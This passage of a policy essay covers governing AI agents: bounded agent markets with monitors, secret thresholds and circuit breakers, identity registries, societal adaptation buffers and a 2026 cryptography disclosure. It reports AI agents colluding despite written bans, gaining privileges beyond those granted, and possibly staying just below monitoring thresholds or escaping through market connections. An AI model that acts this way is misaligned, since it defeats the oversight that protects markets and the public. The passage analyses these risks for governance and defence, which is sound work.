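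Stein estimated use from downloads of public tools, so the figures don't cover what AI companies let their systems do internally. Regulators could still use the method to notice when agents gain access to more serious activities. Stein tried it on tools for financial transactions in a project with the British financial authorities.

CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents in May with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They warned that agents could gain more privileges than they were given, and that it could be unclear who was accountable for their actions. TechInformed reports that some systems can also create further agents to carry out parts of a task without continuous human involvement. Limiting an agent is therefore of little use unless the limit also covers every agent it creates.

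### Bounded markets for AI agents

Even agents with narrow permissions could be dangerous together. If one agent can read confidential files and another can send emails, the two can leak the files. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how to govern large groups of agents. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and Séb Krier, the critic of Plan A, is a co-author. It suggests that AI with general human-level ability might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, though none could do the whole job alone.

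Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping AI agents in a bounded market. The agents would buy and sell services among themselves, but the market's operator would define, monitor and control every connection to the outside world. People would check payments, code and messages before they affected real systems.

Inside the market, permanent barriers would separate different kinds of work, so an agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach one that handles data. Automatic caps would apply if a group of agents suddenly did much better on tests, took an unusually large share of the computing power or created new agents very quickly. The operator could then isolate the group and ration its resources. In an emergency, the operator could disable tools that let agents modify themselves, slow down communication or pause all nonessential activity. Stock exchanges similarly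 use "circuit breakers" to halt trading when prices move too fast.

Agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds to be secret. Secrecy would also make the limits harder to challenge, because a company whose agents had been isolated under a secret threshold could not easily tell whether the operator was treating its competitors the same way.

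The market also has what Tomašev and colleagues call a "leakage problem". The market is useful only if the agents' work affects the outside world, and every connection that allows this is a possible way out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on such markets, acknowledges that a completely sealed market would be useless and that a crisis inside a partly open one could spread to the real economy. Human checks would also be hard to sustain. If agents made a million requests a day and each took a minute to check, the operator would need more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day.

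A bounded market would not prevent a software explosion inside one company, because the company's automated researchers would not need to trade with anyone else. The company could use some of the same barriers internally, for instance by not letting the agents that write training code start a training run. The market would matter more after the company released its agents.

### Written rules and enforced rules

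Some evidence suggests that enforcement inside such a market could work. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with two firms, each run by an AI model that repeatedly decided how much of each product to make. The firms could earn more by dividing the market than by competing. The researchers measured market division by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated production became.

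With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. When the researchers gave the models a written ban on collusion, it still occurred in 44.4%. In another 90 runs, an automatic system monitored production and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, suspensions and fines of up to all of a firm's profit for the round. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%, and average collusion fell with every model and pair of models the researchers tried.

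The experiment is good evidence that penalties influence AI agents more than instructions do, at least when the agents are trying to make money. But enforcement was easy because the enforcer had only two firms to watch, could see everything they produced and could always tell them apart. A fine might not deter an agent that is trying to escape from the market.

### Enforcing limits on many developers

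In an open market, an agent can cheat and then return under a new name. In the model Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) present in *Tempting the Agent*, cheating pays when the immediate gain exceeds the total of the future income the agent would lose, the cost of re-establishing itself and any deposit it would forfeit. Suppose cheating would earn $3,000, while a new identity would cost $100 to establish and reduce future income by $1,000. Cheating would pay, because the agent would lose only $1,100. A $2,000 deposit would raise the loss to $3,100, making cheating unprofitable. But Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work more expensive.

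New identities can be very cheap. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, an open registry for AI agents that runs on three blockchains (shared public ledgers) and has no central authority to vet agents. By mid-May 2026 it had more than 170,000 registrations, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and at least one working service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of coordinated fake activity. Creating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

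Tomašev and colleagues would therefore tie each agent, including agents created by other agents, to a verified legal owner before it could enter the market. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that no widely trusted body exists to issue the identities this would require, and proposes an independent registry whose operator would owe duties to a court or regulator. If an agent broke the rules, the registry could revoke its identity.

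A registry can exclude an agent from a market, but someone running an open-weight model on private computers could ignore it. Rules are easier to enforce through the owners of resources that agents need, because an owner can impose the same conditions on every agent without knowing who developed it. For example, a bank that requires two employees to approve each large transfer slows an agent from an unknown group as much as one from OpenAI. But an agent can look for a bank with looser rules, so banks would need a common standard.

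Tomašev and colleagues suggest that licensed auditors and insurers could certify agents, and that governments should agree on basic standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. They also want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene, partly to guard against capture. Some of the systems for identifying and stopping agents would have to be central, and a powerful group of people or the agents themselves could take over these systems and disable them or use them as weapons.

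Courts can already act against a company they can identify. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The prospect of such a lawsuit may make large companies more careful, but it would do little to deter an anonymous developer, and damages paid afterwards can't undo a catastrophe.

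The most important owners in an intelligence explosion are the companies that operate data centres. A government could require them to get independent approval before assigning thousands of chips to a new training run, whoever the customer was. Because there are few such companies, supervising them would be much easier than supervising every developer. However, the requirement would not cover developers with enough chips of their own.

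## Preparing society to absorb the shock

Anyone who owns enough chips, or runs a capable open-weight model on a private computer, can ignore most of the limits described so far, but society can still reduce the harm they do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, defined as reducing the expected damage from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

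Bernardi and colleagues think that policy on advanced AI has focused too much on controlling the technology, which gets harder as costs fall. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Controls also block both good and bad uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to a terrorist and to a scientist working on a treatment.

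### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Harm from AI follows a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation targets the last three steps.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to trick one of them into revealing a password. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping its employees' contact details private (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails, and it can give very few people access to the most sensitive files (defence). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful to a foreign buyer (remedy).

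Bernardi and colleagues apply the same steps to larger threats.

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media that mislead voters | Criminalise election interference and check that social media accounts belong to people | Label AI-made content and teach voters to question it | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Terrorists who use AI to attack power grids or hospitals | Agree internationally to track and prosecute them | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses first | Keep backup power and rehearse repairs |
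| Institutions that hand important decisions to AI | Restrict automation until systems have proved trustworthy | Require human approval and audit decisions | Remove harmful AI systems from their posts |

Together, imperfect measures can greatly reduce harm. If avoidance prevented half of all attacks, defence stopped 80% of the rest, and remedies halved the damage from those that succeeded, only 5% of the original harm would remain. But remedies can do very little about deaths, so for an attack that mainly kills people, the same avoidance and defence would leave 10% of the harm.

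Someone also has to choose the measures and keep revising them. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society assesses a risk, compares possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked. They call the capacity to do this "resilience", and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure it. The cycle can be very slow; governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. Delay is especially harmful when damage is hard to reverse. Mass unemployment, for example, could lead to political instability that would be much harder to address than the original job losses.

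### The adaptation buffer

How much time society has to prepare depends on how quickly a capability spreads. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner was answering Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. A rule about the most advanced systems applies to only a few developers, but a rule about one fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people every year as the compute it needs falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors there would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces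 of uranium. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls have been enormously costly even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck.

Toner would use the buffer to warn the operators of power grids and other vital systems, build new AI abilities into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous capability for a limited time, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner. If forecasters see a capability coming six months before it first appears, and it then takes four months to spread, defenders have ten months to prepare.

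Judging by the gap between closed and open-weight models, the buffer is now about three or four months for general ability and four to seven months for cybersecurity. It may be longer when a company first finds a capability in an unreleased model, but only defenders the company tells can use the extra time.

An intelligence explosion could give defenders too many threats to prepare for at once, or too little time to prepare for each. Suppose one new dangerous capability appears every year and takes six months to spread. If progress ran ten times as fast and spreading still took six months, defenders would be preparing for five capabilities at once. If capabilities also spread ten times as fast, defenders would have about 18 days to prepare for each. Toner does not like "our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political turmoil.

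Toner also limits the argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than they are. The measures that Bernardi and colleagues suggest against harmful AI decision-makers are therefore less certain to work than those in the other two rows of their table. For instance, removing such a system from its post requires that people still have the power to do so.

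### Attack and repair in two domains

Chan and colleagues expect defenders to keep up with AI-assisted attackers more easily in cybersecurity than in biology because the two fields differ after the design stage.

| Step | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AI can find a flaw and write either an attack or a repair | AI can help design either a virus or a vaccine |
| Production | Copying a repair costs almost nothing | Factories must make every dose |
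| Delivery | Each organisation has to install the repair | Health workers have to reach each person |
| Spread of the attack | Attackers can strike many computers at once | The virus copies itself and needs no further help |

A software company could use AI to find a security flaw, write a fix and test it within hours, but its customers may take much longer to install it. If customers installed the fix on 30% of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, 24% of the original total would still be vulnerable after four months and 12% after six. An attacker needs to find only those computers, and AI would speed up the search.

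The organisations society most depends on may be the last to repair their systems. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations vulnerable to AI that finds old weaknesses. It warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Chan and colleagues note that human procedures can slow defenders even when their software is fast. But money and staff could shorten these delays, and AI could install some of the repairs.

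In biology, faster design helps much less. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and vaccinating the public took longer still. If 100 people caught a new virus and infections doubled every week, more than 100 million people would have caught it after 20 weeks. A vaccine that took eleven months would be far too late for most of them.

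Some of the delay comes from procedure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that a key US meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. If infections double every week, they grow 16-fold during a four-week wait. Shortening the notice period would cost almost nothing, but it has to be done before an outbreak.

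Biological defence therefore depends heavily on measures that work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Toner, who is not a biosecurity specialist, offers as examples stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. The length of the buffer is a poor guide by itself, since four months is enough time to hand out stockpiled masks but not to build a factory to make them.

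Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. Open-weight models have since overtaken those systems in general ability, so that buffer has probably ended or is close to ending.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The most recent test of an adaptation buffer involves cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank logins, private messages and software updates. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet services rely on. Their researchers made the discoveries independently in recent months, while testing unreleased models. Because the weaknesses lie in the mathematics, they are as old as the methods themselves.

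The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the systems, and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, back Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

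Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a senior British official confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to identify the algorithms.

Anthropic and OpenAI still haven't identified them, and are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. Both had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

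Secrecy made the warning harder to understand. On 30 November, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the government's warning to that research, but the companies later said the warning and the research were unrelated. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly.

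Anthropic said the method in its earlier research posed no practical threat but left it "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Organisations that adopt them may therefore have to replace them one day. In its guidance, the NSA accordingly asks organisations to list where they use cryptography and identify equipment that nobody can update. An organisation that can change an algorithm without rebuilding its systems is better prepared than one that has only installed the latest standard.

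The table compares the planned migrations, and the first Covid vaccines, with a buffer of six months.

| Defence | Time needed | Multiple of a six-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Migration by Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 7 months | 1.2 |
| First Covid vaccines, from genome to authorisation | About 11 months | 1.8 |
| Encryption keys in the most important US federal systems, due by 2030 | 3 to 4 years | 6 to 8 |
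| All US federal systems, due by 2035 | 8 to 9 years | 16 to 18 |

The federal deadlines in the table come from Matishak and Martin. Otto gives 2030 for the whole federal transition, which would still take at least six times as long as the buffer. Organisations with less money and fewer specialists may take longer than the companies that found the problem.

Nobody outside the companies and governments involved can say how much of the buffer is left, because the discovery dates are secret. Other developers might need longer than six months to repeat the work without knowing which algorithms to examine. But they know from the announcement that there is something to find, and the companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries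 from making the same discoveries.

It is already too late to protect some information. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can read it once they have the means. Changing the encryption algorithm protects future messages, but not copies they have already stored. A government can only limit the damage from those copies, for instance by changing any passwords or plans they contain.

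The disclosure went well in one important respect, because defenders learned of the weaknesses before any known attack. That depended on two companies choosing to report what they found and a government being willing to act. It also happened at today's pace of progress, so several more discoveries of the same kind did not arrive during the few months of consultation.

### Preparations that have to come early

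A common hope is that superintelligent AI, if it is trustworthy, will solve the other problems an intelligence explosion creates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts that it could solve some of them, but lists three reasons why other opportunities may close before it can help:

- Precedents: early decisions, such as the first laws on a new technology, influence later ones.
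- Time lags: some preparations take years, however good the advice.
- The veil of ignorance: people may agree to share power while nobody knows who will end up with it, but the eventual winner has little reason to.

The veil of ignorance may be the first of these to disappear. Three American companies are now nearly level, so each would benefit if the others promised to share power. If one company got far ahead, it would give up much more by keeping such a promise than by breaking it.

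Emergency plans are an obvious preparation, but they take time to put in place. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Chan and colleagues want governments to have plans ready for severe job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI. A plan can settle in advance who is in charge and what they may do, so officials don't spend the first day of a crisis deciding this.

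Governments could also respond faster by using AI. If a department takes a year to buy an AI system and progress speeds up tenfold in the meantime, the system could be out of date by as much as ten years of progress at today's pace when it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend removing unnecessary obstacles to government use. But replacing officials with AI also makes a coup easier. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and publishing key information about how they are supposed to behave.

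Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society groups to get timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and challenge unlawful uses of the technology. For instance, a journalist could use it to search thousands of contracts, or a tenant could use it to contest an automated eviction. This protection would weaken if companies kept their best systems for internal research.

Institutions could check one another in a similar way. Evans and colleagues propose giving parts of government AI systems with distinct values, such as transparency or due process, to examine the systems used by companies and other branches. A labour department's AI might test a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might judge whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems would check the government's in return. Without such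 systems, they argue, a financial regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms.

These checks would work only if the systems were independent. Suppose two auditing systems each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if both use the same underlying model, they may miss the same 10%. Courts and ministries would therefore need to buy from different developers, and there are currently only a few leading ones. They would also need staff who could tell when an auditing system was wrong, and training them takes time.

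### The case for speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the list of triggers for a slowdown, also wants to develop defensive technology much faster. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticises a well-known scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the scenario, the leading system gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Buterin finds this inconsistent, because the same scenario has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

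The biological defences Buterin proposes would work against many diseases at once. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, rapid warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together they would cut it 18-fold, within his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold. He concludes that this would stop even measles from spreading.

That is true only near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction brings this to one or fewer, so an outbreak would not grow. A tenfold reduction leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so the outbreak would still grow. Coverage is just as important. If the measures covered only half of the situations in which a virus spreads, total transmission would fall by less than half. The measures could still save many lives by slowing an outbreak while people waited for a vaccine.

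In cybersecurity, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually. Attackers would have an advantage if they alone had a superhuman tool for finding flaws, but if everyone had one, developers could remove the flaws from important software before releasing it. He admits that many security experts are less optimistic, and part of his evidence is a trend in error rates that an AI research tool compiled. The cryptography disclosure shows a limit to this approach, because even perfectly written software is insecure if the mathematics it relies on is weak.

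Buterin's third concern is persuasion, since people talked out of defending themselves won't use any of these technologies. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so they don't face a superhuman persuader alone. Universal adoption would be hard to achieve within a few years, but he thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers would be a useful start.

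Defence may still lose in some domains, however early it starts. In Chan and colleagues' comparison of viruses and vaccines, attackers have a lasting advantage, which a head start for defenders can reduce but not remove. That advantage could grow if AI that can help design a virus arrives before adequate safeguards against misuse. Buterin himself says a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous. His arguments also leave out mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) and mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks people could defend against both.

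Buterin aims for less than complete protection. A powerful AI system would have a strong position to lose, so it might not attack if there were a good chance that the attack would partly fail. This reasoning is much weaker for a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive.

Buterin's case for defence also requires the second-strongest AI to be reasonably close to the strongest, and an intelligence explosion could widen the gap between them from months to years. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, so he favours slowing the most advanced AI, opposes a race for dominance, and wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power.

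Spreading AI capabilities helps attackers as well as defenders, so the best policy may differ between domains. In cybersecurity, a company can give defenders a new model a few months before releasing it, which is enough time to repair many systems. In biology, a few months would not be enough to vaccinate a population against a new virus, so governments would have to build up general defences years ahead. They would also have to restrict the most dangerous capabilities for as long as they could, though Toner is probably right that restricting them will get harder every year.
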